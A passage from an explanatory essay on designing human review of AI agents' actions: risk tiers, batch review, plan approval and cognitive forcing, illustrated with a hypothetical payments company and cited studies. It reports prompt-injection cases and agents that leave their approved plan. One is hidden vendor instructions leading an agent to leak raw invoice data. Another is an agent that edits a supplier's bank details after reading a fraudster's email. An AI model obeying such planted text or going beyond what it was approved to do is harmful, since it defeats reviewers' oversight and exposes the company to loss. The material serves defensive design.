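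A reviewer can also approve a pattern once and let matching actions proceed without further review. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business for people who build agents, recommends tying each such approval to a specific command or resource, making it revocable and excluding the riskier actions. Without such limits, people often write much broader approvals. Anthropic reports that 5% of active command-line users allow any shell command, and that another 43% have rules for programs such as the Python interpreter, which are nearly as broad because a Python script can do almost anything. At the payments company, a reasonable standing approval would be "this rent, to this account, up to €3,000 a month", whereas "all payments to existing suppliers" would have let the €48,200 payment to the fraudster through without review.

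Software can run some checks before a person sees a recommendation. It can compare an account number with the one used last time, look for a duplicate invoice and check the amount against the order, all faster and more reliably than a clerk. Checks that need judgment are harder to automate. In March, Anthropic reported that its checker, a language model, wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone dangerously beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic said that switching to the checker is "arguably a regression" for somebody who reviews every action carefully.

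Among sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

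Sorting recommendations is supported more by evidence that not sorting them fails than by trials of sorting itself. Much guidance recommends sorting, but the evidence for it in medicine is modest. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that single-site studies have shown tiered alerts to be feasible.

### Five hundred payments and 1,200 minutes

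The payments agent proposes 500 payments a week, and 10 of them are wrong. Spending six minutes on each payment would take 3,000 minutes, but the company's reviewers have only 1,200 minutes a week between them. If they divided their time equally, each payment would get 2.4 minutes, which is enough to read the screen but rarely enough to phone a supplier.

The AWS guidance places all financial transactions among the higher-risk operations, so the company has to sort payments within that category itself. It treats a payment as high-risk if the supplier is new, if the account number has changed in the past 60 days, or if the amount is above €25,000. A payment is medium-risk if it differs from the order or from the supplier's usual pattern, and the rest are low-risk.

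| Tier | Payments | Wrong payments | Review | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 40 | 2 | Strict verification, 12 minutes each | 480 |
| Medium risk | 160 | 4 | Single review, 3 minutes each | 480 |
| Low risk | 300 | 4 | 10 batches of 30, 20 minutes a batch | 200 |
| Total | 500 | 10 | | 1,160 |

The fraudulent payment to the packaging firm now qualifies for the high tier both because of its amount and because its account changed recently. A reviewer has twelve minutes to check it, which is enough time to phone the supplier.

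The company can't know in advance how many wrong payments are in each tier, so it would have to estimate the numbers by auditing past payments. These estimates matter because the tiers don't separate good payments from bad ones cleanly. In the high tier, 5% of payments are wrong, compared with 2.5% in the medium tier and 1.3% in the low tier. If the company stopped reviewing the low tier, it would save 200 minutes but miss four of the ten errors.

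The company spends 240 minutes of review for every wrong payment in the high tier and only 50 for every wrong payment in the low tier. This allocation makes sense only if high-tier errors cost much more. Suppose that a wrong payment costs €40,000 in the high tier and €800 in the low tier. Each minute of review then covers about €167 of potential loss in the high tier and €16 in the low tier. If the two costs were close, the company should move review time to the low-tier batches, provided that reviewers would use it to find more errors there.

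### Where the sorting goes wrong

Review tiers based only on the category of an action miss actions that are dangerous because of their context. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, but sending the file would break the user's rule because of the rows the agent copied earlier. Uploading code is likewise routine when the destination is the team's private repository, but it leaks the code if the repository is public.

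Hossain and colleagues tested what reviewers need to see in such cases. Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of which broke the user's rules. Participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests when they saw a short description of the action, 43.3% when they saw its exact details, and 32.5% when they saw the user's original instructions plus a full log of earlier steps. A fourth group saw the log's facts organized around one sentence stating the consequence, such as that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. This group approved 24.2%, but the difference from the plain log was uncertain, with an adjusted estimate ranging from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more.

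Most of the improvement therefore came from showing people the exact details of the action, the original instructions and the log. Reading this took time. The median decision time rose from 16 seconds to 33 with the consequence statement and 39 with the log. People also approved fewer legitimate requests with the consequence statement, 85.8% compared with 91.7%. A clerk who sees that 2% of payments are wrong would probably be less suspicious than people who saw that 50% of cases were wrong.

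Broad rules by category did worse still in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In this experiment, 113 participants without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

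The group with standing rules blocked 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those who decided on everything and 54% for those with the model's help. Its members had understandably chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, since neither "allow" nor "never" suits a category like spending money, which includes both booking the airport ride the user wanted and buying a lounge pass nobody had mentioned. They therefore still had to make these decisions during the day, and they approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they saw.

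Both groups with fewer prompts (10 and about 11, against 18) blocked less, which suggests that fewer prompts don't make people more careful. But the whole session took about eleven minutes, hardly long enough for fatigue to set in, and Yan added some participants to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended. It is safer to conclude that removing prompts frees reviewers' attention but doesn't ensure that they give it to the remaining prompts.

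Rating each request individually addresses the weakness of category-based tiers. AWS recommends combining fixed properties, such as the kind of action and what it affects, with signals at the time of the request, such as unusual frequency or recent anomalies. The payments company's 60-day rule is one such signal. By category alone, the fraudulent payment would count as routine, because "payment to an existing supplier, matching order" describes it accurately.

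Sorting also fails if the agent under review supplies the risk rating. The payments agent accepted the fraudster's email as genuine, so it would have rated the new bank details low-risk because the supplier had apparently confirmed them. AWS warns against relying on any language model that has read the same untrusted content as the request. It recommends using fixed rules for the final decision, with a model's assessment as an optional input that the rules re-check. Anthropic uses a model as the checker but hides the agent's messages and the material the agent has read, so that neither the agent nor a planted instruction can influence the check. As a result, the checker sometimes lacks the information to identify where a detail in the request came from.

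Independence doesn't guarantee accuracy, either. Yan had a language model sort software tools into categories from their descriptions, and in a simulation of "never" rules it failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Fixed rules can also be evaded, since a fraudster who learns the €25,000 threshold can send an invoice for €24,000. The payments company has 40 minutes left over each week, enough to review 13 randomly chosen low-risk payments individually, at three minutes each.

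Finally, a well-chosen request can reach a person who isn't able to judge it. At the payments company, the clerk can recognise a strange account number, but only warehouse staff know whether the goods on the invoice arrived. Mitchell and colleagues note that even experts rely on AI too much slightly outside their field, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language. In the study by Ancker and colleagues, nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts, though both groups accepted fewer than 1%. The researchers suggest that nurse practitioners may follow guidelines more closely or have less training in pharmacology. Nobody checked which group was right, but the same warning had different effects depending on who received it. A request can also come at the wrong time. A doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert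 Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and being asked to update the resuscitation status, which was not a priority at that moment.

Reviewers also need the authority to refuse, and more options than approve and reject. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that let the reviewer attach comments or changes to an approval. Salerno and colleagues recommend separating the refusal of one action from the refusal of a whole approach, since an agent that receives only a simple refusal may look for another way to do the same thing. If nobody answers in time, AWS would normally have the system block the action and pass the request to someone else. These options don't help if refusing is too difficult for the reviewer. If the clerk needs the purchasing manager's consent to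 hold a payment, and the manager's delivery depends on that payment, the clerk has to either approve it or argue with her superior.

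## Grouping related actions for review

At 20 minutes for a batch of 30, the payments company's clerk has 40 seconds for each low-risk payment, too little to open and read every invoice. Unless the batch lets her see something that 30 separate prompts would not, it only makes careless approval quicker.

### Three arrangements called batching

A *held queue* collects unrelated requests for the reviewer to handle in one sitting. In breast screening in England, for example, specialists read the mammograms of 30 to 50 women in a batch, typically without a break, at about two women a minute, according to *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the protocol of a trial on reading order. A queue reduces interruptions, but the reviewer still judges each case separately, because one woman's images give no information about the next woman's.

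Mitchell and colleagues describe *batch review*, in which an agent completes a logical unit of work and then presents it as a *diff*, a programmer's list of what the work added, removed or changed. A coding agent can finish before review because its edits can stay in a separate copy until someone accepts them. The payments agent has to prepare its 30 transfers and wait for review before sending any of them.

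In *plan approval*, the reviewer agrees to a list of intended steps before the agent carries out any of them. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) counts such previews among the most practical forms of oversight for agents that operate a computer, alongside separate confirmation of any irreversible, ambiguous or unusual step. A plan can reveal that the agent has misunderstood the job, for instance by proposing to pay every open invoice when the company wanted to pay only those due this week, but it can't reveal a wrong account number that the agent has yet to look up.

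All three save the reviewer from following every step, which many people don't do anyway. Only 30.8% of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey review an agent's changes step by step. One interviewee felt that watching too closely made a person "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it.

### What a set of actions reveals

Suppose the agent proposes paying a cleaning firm €640. The firm, the account and the purchase order look right, and a clerk who sees only this prompt has no reason to refuse. If the clerk sees the payment in a list instead, the line above might show that the company paid the same firm €640 nine days ago, on an invoice whose number differs by one character.

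A list also lets the clerk see totals. Two invoices for €24,000 from one supplier each stay under the €25,000 threshold for strict verification, but together they come to €48,000. She can also notice an action that the agent never proposed. If the company rents twelve sites and the list includes only eleven rents, a payment is missing. No single prompt could have revealed this, because the agent doesn't ask about a payment it has forgotten.

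Seeing things side by side can also change the standard by which people judge them. When Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman had people choose candidates for a task, those who assessed one candidate at a time leaned on gender stereotypes, while those who compared candidates went by past performance. A clerk in accounts payable is looking for one rare bad item rather than the best of a few, so the benefit of comparison there is probably more modest. If a courier's bill for €490 appears under six bills of about €400, the clerk doesn't have to remember what couriers usually charge.

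The experiments on AI agents don't isolate this benefit. Researchers would have to show some reviewers the actions one prompt at a time and others the same actions as a set, with the same information in both. Hossain and colleagues put identical facts in their log and their linked display, but participants still judged one request at a time. Other experiments vary when people check an agent's work, or whether they see its plan. The case for batch review of an agent's actions therefore rests on reasoning and on evidence from other kinds of work.

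### Building the set

A batch should contain actions that the reviewer can judge using the same information. Twelve rent payments belong together because the clerk can check them all against the same schedule of leases, but arriving on the same afternoon is not reason enough to group payments. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), an interview study of 17 developers, participants did something similar before handing work to an agent. They split large tasks into pieces that had few side effects and that they could test independently.

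Each group must keep together the items that a reviewer would want to compare. If a cleaning invoice is in Tuesday's batch and its duplicate is in Friday's, a reviewer who sees only one batch at a time can't spot the duplicate. Sorting by supplier and showing the last few payments to each one makes the duplicate visible.

Irreversible actions stay out of the batch, even when they belong to the same job. For example, a change to a supplier's bank details goes through strict verification separately. The batch should still include a note that the change is pending, so that the clerk knows about it when she reviews the supplier's invoice.

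Next, the software puts the exceptions at the top and gives the reason for each one ("largest bill in twelve months"). It should rank them using past payments and fixed rules because, as with the risk ratings, a deceived agent would misjudge its own proposals. For the same reason, Hossain and colleagues recommend that the display take the action, the recipient and the history from a trusted record of events, never from the agent's account. They also recommend quoting the user's original instruction word for word and showing where evidence is missing.

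Finally, the clerk needs a way to refuse one payment and release the other 29. If the batch has a single button, refusing a €640 duplicate means paying 29 suppliers late, and she will be tempted to approve it. Separate refusals create a smaller problem, which is repeated review. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that when developers asked an agent to fix one fault, they felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed something else too. The system can prevent most of this by locking approved items and showing only what has changed since approval. If an approved item does change, its approval should lapse.

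### How large a batch should be

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to calculate the interval between checks when each step of the work builds on the last. The researchers first watched eight people supervise agents. When a result was wrong, people went back through the history from the beginning, found the first mistake, corrected it and had the agent redo everything after it. The researchers then built a model of this pattern that places checks to minimise the expected total time. Its inputs are how long a person takes to confirm a step, how long it takes to locate an error, how long the agent takes to redo a step, and the probability that each step is right.

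The chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of steps. In one of their tasks, a cooking game, the agent got each step right 93% of the time, so it would complete all 16 steps correctly in only about 31% of runs (0.93 to the power of 16). A reviewer who waited until the end would usually have to discard work.

The researchers then had 48 people supervise simulated agents through tasks of 8 to 16 steps, once with a single check at the end and once with the checks that the model recommended. The extra checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229. They saved about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Each check took 38% less time, since people had to think only about the most recent steps, and 39 of the 48 preferred having the extra checks.

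The study measured time, not missed errors, so it can't show that smaller batches help reviewers catch more. Its reasoning also doesn't fit the payments well, because a wrong payment to the cleaning firm doesn't affect the rent payment that follows. The company loses little by checking both at the end. But participants also wanted fewer checks on tasks they considered simple, such as filling a shopping cart, even though agents often failed at them. A company that lets staff choose batch sizes may therefore get the largest batches for the tasks the agent does worst.

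When items are independent, the reviewer's attention limits the batch size, a problem programmers and radiologists have more experience with. SmartBear, a company that sells review software, studied code reviews at Cisco and found that reviewers reported fewer defects per line as changes grew. It recommended keeping each review to a few hundred lines. A code change resembles a batch of agent actions quite closely, since its parts are related and reviewers see them as a diff. But the study didn't assign change sizes at random, so the larger changes may have contained more routine code, with fewer defects per line to find.

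The mammogram studies are much larger. Burnside and colleagues reported in 2005 that radiologists recalled fewer women for further tests when they read screening mammograms in uninterrupted batches, without a significant change in the cancers they found. That favours setting aside time for review over answering requests between other jobs.

*Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* used about 3 million readings to examine what happens further into a batch. Readers correctly flagged 7.2 cancers per 1,000 readings at the first three positions and 3.8 per 1,000 after position 66. The rate of missed cancers didn't rise, so the later positions must have contained fewer cancers, and the drop doesn't show a collapse in attention. The modelled *sensitivity*, the share of cancers that readers caught, fell only from 88.7% at position 10 to 87.7% at position 60. Readers also raised fewer false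 alarms about healthy women. They seem to have grown slightly more inclined to call images normal, which in a payments office would mean approving more payments, both good and bad.

*Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) found a similar drift much earlier in a session. Across more than 170,000 cases and seven readers, the recall rate was 2.3% higher in the first ten cases after a break of over an hour than in the next ten. Recall rates alone don't show whether the extra recalls found any cancers.

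The best batch size seems to depend on how much a reader must look at per case. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* reports that accuracy tended to worsen when readers took more than 50 scans in one batch, whereas the study of 3 million readings had suggested that batches of 60 to 70 mammograms were best. An MRI scan has more images than a mammogram, which may tire readers sooner. Similarly, batches should be smaller for payments that require comparing an invoice, an order and a delivery note than for monthly phone bills.

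I wouldn't take any of these numbers as a limit for the clerk. Radiologists are specialists at a visual task, a second specialist reads every case, and their batches are queues of held cases, where comparing neighbouring cases doesn't help. But the studies suggest that a competent person can review several dozen short cases without a sharp drop in performance. A batch of 30 is a reasonable place to start if the company then measures what its own reviewers miss.

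Radiologists and the clerk do share one difficulty, since both are looking for something rare. In laboratory search experiments by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people missed a much larger share of targets when targets were rare than when they were common. Four of the company's 300 low-risk payments are wrong, so at least six of the ten batches contain no errors. A clerk can review batches correctly all morning and find nothing. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger in approving agents' actions when violations are this rare.

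### Thirty payments, one of them wrong

The clerk can open five payments in full at three minutes each and still have five minutes for the remaining 25 rows, or 12 seconds a row. If one of the 30 payments is wrong and she picks her five at random, she has a 17% chance of opening it. For a 90% chance, she would have to open 27 payments, which would take 81 minutes.

Sorting payments changes how likely a reviewer is to catch a problem. Each payment below passed the company's tier rules on its own and ranks high only because of how it compares with the others or with past payments.

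| Place in the list | Payment | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cleaning firm, €640 | Same amount nine days ago; invoice numbers differ by one character |
| 2 | Courier, €490 | Largest bill in twelve months |
| 3 and 4 | Stationery, €310 and €295 | Two orders on the same day |
| 5 | Electrician, €880 | Order dated one day after the invoice |
| 6 to 30 | Rents, phones, water | Account, amount and date as usual |

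The courier had a busy month, two departments ran out of paper, and somebody forgot to raise the electrician's order in time. The cleaning invoice is a duplicate, so the clerk refuses it and releases the rest.

Suppose the ranking puts the wrong payment in the top five in 80% of the batches that contain one. If the clerk opens those five and recognises the error when she sees it, she catches 80% of errors instead of 17% in the same quarter of an hour. The company would have to measure the ranking's hit rate on past errors, because the improvement depends on it. If the clerk only ever opens the top five, she has almost no chance of investigating the other 20% of errors, because 12 seconds a row is enough to notice a strange amount but not to check an invoice.

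She could therefore open the top four payments and one chosen at random from the other 26. The random pick will rarely find the error in any one batch. But at ten batches a week, the company would have about 500 random picks a year, enough to get some idea of which errors the ranking misses.

### What plan approval catches

Plan approval has had more direct testing than batch review. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested an assistant built on GPT-3.5 with 248 people, who used it for six simulated everyday tasks, including currency trades, an alarm and a trip to Japan. Half of the initial plans had flaws. Some participants could edit the plan before the assistant began, some could check and correct each action as the assistant worked, and others could do both or neither. The table gives the share of tasks with a correct result.

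| Task | Neither | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency: the plan put two trades in one step | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Alarm: the plan was sound | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip: the plan was sound, but the assistant often chose a wrong itinerary | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

In the currency task, only people who could edit the plan could have prevented the error, and most of them missed it. In the alarm task, people who edited the plan made a good one worse. In the trip task, the plan contained nothing to object to, so only people who checked the actions could intervene. Over all six tasks, neither editing the plan nor checking the actions made a consistent difference.

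People were also poor judges of the plans. On the three tasks that began with flawed plans, between 3% and 27% of participants, depending on the task and the group, were right about whether to trust the plan. The researchers suspect that the plans' clear, logical structure made them look plausible. Even with plans of the highest quality, the assistant carried out 235 of 717 tasks wrongly. In nearly half of those failures, it chose the right action but supplied a wrong detail. For example, a plan to pay the packaging firm can be correct even if the assistant then sends the money to the wrong account.

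GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and a current agent would surely carry out a good plan more reliably, so the error rates are out of date. The participants were also paid crowdworkers with no money of their own at stake. Even so, someone reviewing a plan can't see mistakes the agent hasn't made yet.

Newer findings on plans are somewhat more favorable. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people did not get correspondingly better at stopping those actions once they were visible. Plans thus seem to help more by preventing problematic actions than by helping reviewers stop them. In an experiment with 214 people, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) found that asking reviewers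 of a writing plan about its hidden assumptions reduced overreliance.

Reviewers get into worse trouble when they treat an approved plan as a record of what happened. Several of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed judged finished work by the plan, because a plan is much easier to read than code. One said of the agent, "I don't care what it does in between." Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company and most gave their agents small tasks, so we can't tell from the study how common the habit is. It may do little harm in small tasks, but it could be ruinous for the payments company. The clerk might approve a plan to match invoices and prepare transfers, and while carrying it out the agent might read an email and edit a supplier's bank details, which wasn't in the plan.

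The remedy is to compare the approved plan with the system's own log and list every action that wasn't in the plan. Here the list would have one line, the edited supplier record. Simple software can produce such a list when the actions are few and well defined. In longer runs, the hard part is deciding which departures matter. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a benchmark for automated monitors that attempt this. The monitors look for consequential choices that the agent didn't tell the user about, such as an assumption it made when the instructions were incomplete, and point to the evidence so the user can check it.

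### How errors get through a batch

The comparison that exposes a €640 duplicate can also lead the clerk to approve a harmful invoice because it resembles the sound ones around it. A dishonest supplier who normally bills between €550 and €620 can add a fictitious invoice for €590, and the software will place it near the bottom with the phone bills. Comparison fails completely when every row contains the same mistake. If the agent applies last year's tax rate to all 30 invoices, none stands out, and the clerk will notice the error only if a figure from outside the batch, such as the current rate, is shown alongside them.

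Even a good display may not help reviewers catch errors that lie in the connections between actions. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, participants using a plain log approved 7 of 30 requests that broke the user's rules through a dependency across several steps. With the display that linked the evidence to its consequence, they also approved 7 of 30. These numbers are small, but the researchers suspect that one sentence is too short to explain a chain of several files, and they suggest drawing the chain or setting it out step by step.

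The software behind the display also makes mistakes. In a separate test, the monitor that Hossain and colleagues built flagged 38 of 40 violations that were evident from a single action, but only 69 of 80 that depended on earlier ones. A clerk who has learned that trouble appears at the top of the list may stop looking further down. A helpful interface can make this worse. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested displays of an agent's steps, and according to Hossain and colleagues, a design that helped people find errors faster also raised their false confidence. Nobody in Hossain and colleagues' study saw a wrong summary, so it doesn't measure how often people would catch one.

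Fatigue most affects the rows reviewed last. Putting the exceptions first helps here too, because the clerk reaches them while she is fresh, but the same rows shouldn't always sit at the bottom. If the software sorts the unremarkable payments by supplier name every week, the clerk will always be tired when she reaches the water company. Shuffling those 25 rows does no harm, as long as payments to the same supplier stay together.

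Adding a second reviewer who goes through the batch in a different order may not catch more errors. A trial tested this idea in English cancer screening, where both readers normally see the cases in the same order and so may tire at the same point. *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance* reports that the trial found no overall difference in cancer detection. The company would probably do better to have its clerk do something else between batches.

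## Making the reviewer stop and think: delays, questions and withheld recommendations

The payments company allows three minutes for each of its 160 medium-risk payments, but nothing on the screen requires the clerk to take that long. If a printing firm bills €1,900 against an order for €1,600, and the agent proposes paying in full with the note "price rise confirmed by supplier", the clerk can still press Approve after four seconds.

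Cognitive forcing functions target approvals like this one. They are added steps that give the clerk a chance to think about the payment but no new facts about it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) lists medical examples such as a checklist, a pause before making a diagnosis, and a requirement to rule out an alternative.

### Five kinds of friction

The simplest kind is a delay, where the software holds back the recommendation for, say, 30 seconds. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to form a guess while they waited and then check the recommendation against it. To do that, they need to see the case during the delay. A clerk can work out what the company owes the printer if she can see the invoice and the order, but if the screen is blank she will probably turn to something else. A designer could instead show the recommendation at once and lock only the Approve button,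 but then the clerk would read the case with the agent's answer already in mind.

The software can instead hide the recommendation behind a button and show it only on request. People who ask for advice may read it more carefully, and they may have started on the problem before asking. Some evidence also suggests that people hold more firmly to their first idea when unrequested advice contradicts it. But a clerk who clicks the button as soon as each payment opens still sees the advice first. The clerk also has to see the agent's proposal at some point, because it is what she is approving, whereas a doctor can make a diagnosis without ever opening the AI's suggestion.

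With a partial explanation, the reviewer gets some of the AI's reasoning and has to complete it. For the printing firm, the screen could show the new price per thousand leaflets and the quantity ordered, and leave the multiplication to the clerk. If she gets €1,750, she has found a problem. But if the error is in the part the designer left out, a partial explanation makes it harder to find.

Requiring a reason makes the clerk write down why she is approving, and if she can't think of one, she should notice that. But she can type "matches order" 160 times a week without looking at an order. A drop-down menu is worse, because she can pick "price change" from the same place every time.

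A question such as "What would make this payment wrong?" prompts the reviewer to look for a reason not to pay. The best answers name something she can check. If her answer is "Nobody here agreed to the new price", she can check with the purchasing manager, but "it might be fraud" gives her nothing specific to check.

### The founding experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing designs using photographs of meals. Participants recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten. They then picked a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour from a second list of about ten. Guessing would get the first choice right about 10% of the time and both choices right about 1% of the time.

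A simulated AI helped them and identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. When it was wrong, it overlooked the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and suggested replacing the second highest, which contained little carbohydrate. The error was therefore visible in the photograph.

Some participants worked without AI. Others saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation that gave the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity. One version of this design also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. In the three forcing designs, participants clicked a button to see the same suggestion and explanation, waited 30 seconds while being told that the AI was processing the image, or gave their own answer first and could then change it.

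Each person answered two blocks of twelve scored questions, with a different design in each block. The AI was wrong on three questions per block. The researchers removed 49 people who had mostly chosen ingredients that weren't on the plate and 12 who had seen only designs the paper doesn't report, which left 199 participants.

| | No AI | Explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
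| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's ingredient when the AI was wrong (overreliance) | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Some other wrong ingredient when the AI was wrong | n/a | 27% | 26% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

People who would have found the right ingredient about half the time on their own found it 8% of the time when the AI gave wrong advice with an ordinary explanation. Forcing recovered 19 of the 41 percentage points lost, but it made no significant difference to accuracy over all questions. Every group did worse than the AI would have done alone.

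The reduction in overreliance also depends on which choice one counts. Overreliance fell from 64% to 48% on the first choice, which ingredient to remove. On the whole decision, which also included choosing a replacement, people followed the wrong suggestion 30% of the time with explanations and 26% with forcing, a difference that could be due to chance.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, but this is weak evidence that they work equally well, because only a fraction of the participants used each one. The experiment supports interrupting people, but it does not show whether a delay or a button works better.

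The participants were also beginners, who spent about fifteen minutes on a task with nothing at stake beyond $2.50 and a small bonus for the best performer. Buçinca and colleagues expect the result to carry over to other settings, because experts take mental shortcuts too. But twelve questions per design are too few to show whether a 30-second wait still makes reviewers think when they reach their hundredth payment.

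### Do people just reject more?

A clerk who finds the delay irritating, or who takes the question as a hint that something is wrong, might refuse more payments, valid or not. Overreliance would fall even though she had become no better at spotting errors.

The meal data count against the strongest version of this objection. With forcing, the share of people who chose the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, while the share who chose a wrong ingredient other than the AI's suggestion hardly changed (27% and 26%). If forcing had only pushed people away from the AI's suggestion, many of them should have chosen another wrong ingredient.

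The objection still has something to it. From the averages in the table, one can work out that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with explanations and 67% with forcing. Treated as hit and false-alarm rates, the figures put d′ at about 0.2 with explanations and 0.5 with forcing, while c moves from about −0.5 to −0.2. So people discriminated better and also became less inclined to accept. (The five-point loss comes from rounded averages and may be noise.)

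This would also explain why overall accuracy didn't improve. In a block of twelve questions, people with forcing gained on average roughly half a correct answer on the three where the AI was wrong, but lost nearly as much on the nine where it was right.

The payments company has a much less favourable mix, with four wrong payments among the 160 in its medium tier. If forcing changed the clerk's behaviour by the same amounts, she would stop 0.64 more wrong payments a week and delay about eight more correct ones, or about twelve for each wrong payment stopped. That may well be worth it, although the more careful reviewer would again have lower accuracy.

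*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* examines how a recommendation affects the amount of evidence people want. In the experiment, 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of sixteen words. Some had no help. The rest had help based on GPT-4 outputs that were right 70% of the time, in one of four forms: a recommendation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations, or the tools and evidence without a recommendation.

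In this study, c measures how much evidence people needed before saying that the theme was present, whether or not the AI had said so. All three groups that saw a recommendation needed less evidence than people working alone. The drop in c was 0.19 with the bare recommendation, 0.21 with the exploration tools and 0.34 with the explanation. People who got evidence but no recommendation did not differ detectably in c from people working alone. The exploration tools, which were meant to help people consider alternatives, therefore didn't cancel the effect as long as the recommendation stayed on the screen.

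This shift isn't necessarily harmful. People without AI were very strict (c was about 1.16) and presumably missed themes as a result. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, so the recommendation changed which mistakes people made more than how many. Knowledge of the subject improved people's discrimination but had no effect on their threshold, which suggests that experience won't protect the clerk from this shift.

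If reviewers shift toward saying yes on less evidence, the way a company words the decision could matter a lot. A clerk with this tendency would let more bad payments through if the question is "Is this payment in order?", but would raise more false alarms if it is "Is anything wrong with this payment?" The experiment didn't test the wording, so this is only a possibility, but a company could easily test it.

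Participants whose recommendation was withheld took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those given a bare recommendation, and were no more accurate overall. Their discrimination improved more than any other group's between the first ten decisions and the last ten, but twenty decisions are too few to tell whether this would eventually have given them an advantage.

### Partial explanations and pointed questions

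*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested partial explanations in two experiments. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network in which each link had a length. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone saw a suggested solution, with either no explanation, a full one or a partial one.

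Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This result fits poorly with the theory of cognitive forcing, which predicts that people think harder when they have to fill a gap. It fits better with the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues, where people checked when checking took little effort. A reviewer can easily add up a complete path through a network and compare it with another, but half a path leaves more work, which some people won't do.

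The finding doesn't justify a general rule that more explanation is better, because full explanations have often failed elsewhere. In both of these tasks, a reader can check the explanation against what is on the screen, but the agent's note about the printing firm's price rise can't be checked that way.

The most relevant test of asking reviewers questions is the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues on AI-written plans. Their 214 participants worked through five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, an AI supplied a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans each contained one deliberate error, either a wrong step, a missing step or a set of irrelevant steps, and the draft repeated it.

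Participants rated how ready the work was before and after a task that varied by group. One group picked a step of the plan and said what the AI must have assumed in choosing it. A second group picked the most critical step and said what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and the control group only clicked "Proceed".

The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to the mental effort that people reported. Asking both questions seemed to be no better than asking one, and possibly worse. The assumptions question may have worked best because an assumption is already in the plan, while a "what if" question makes people imagine consequences. In the printing firm example, "What is the agent assuming about the extra €300?" directs the reviewer to the supplier's email, while "What happens if this payment fails?" only leads them to think about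 how the printer would react.

Participants could choose from a list of possible assumptions instead of writing their own, so some of the benefit may have come from hints in the list and not from being made to think. In a real system, somebody has to write those options, and if the payments agent writes them, it may leave out the assumption that the email is genuine.

Ghosh and colleagues also say that the Buçinca experiment required people to consider why a suggestion might be wrong, but none of its three designs did that. There is therefore less evidence for asking "What would make this wrong?" than a reader would expect from the number of citations, and most of it comes from related questions like the one about assumptions.

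### Where forcing added nothing

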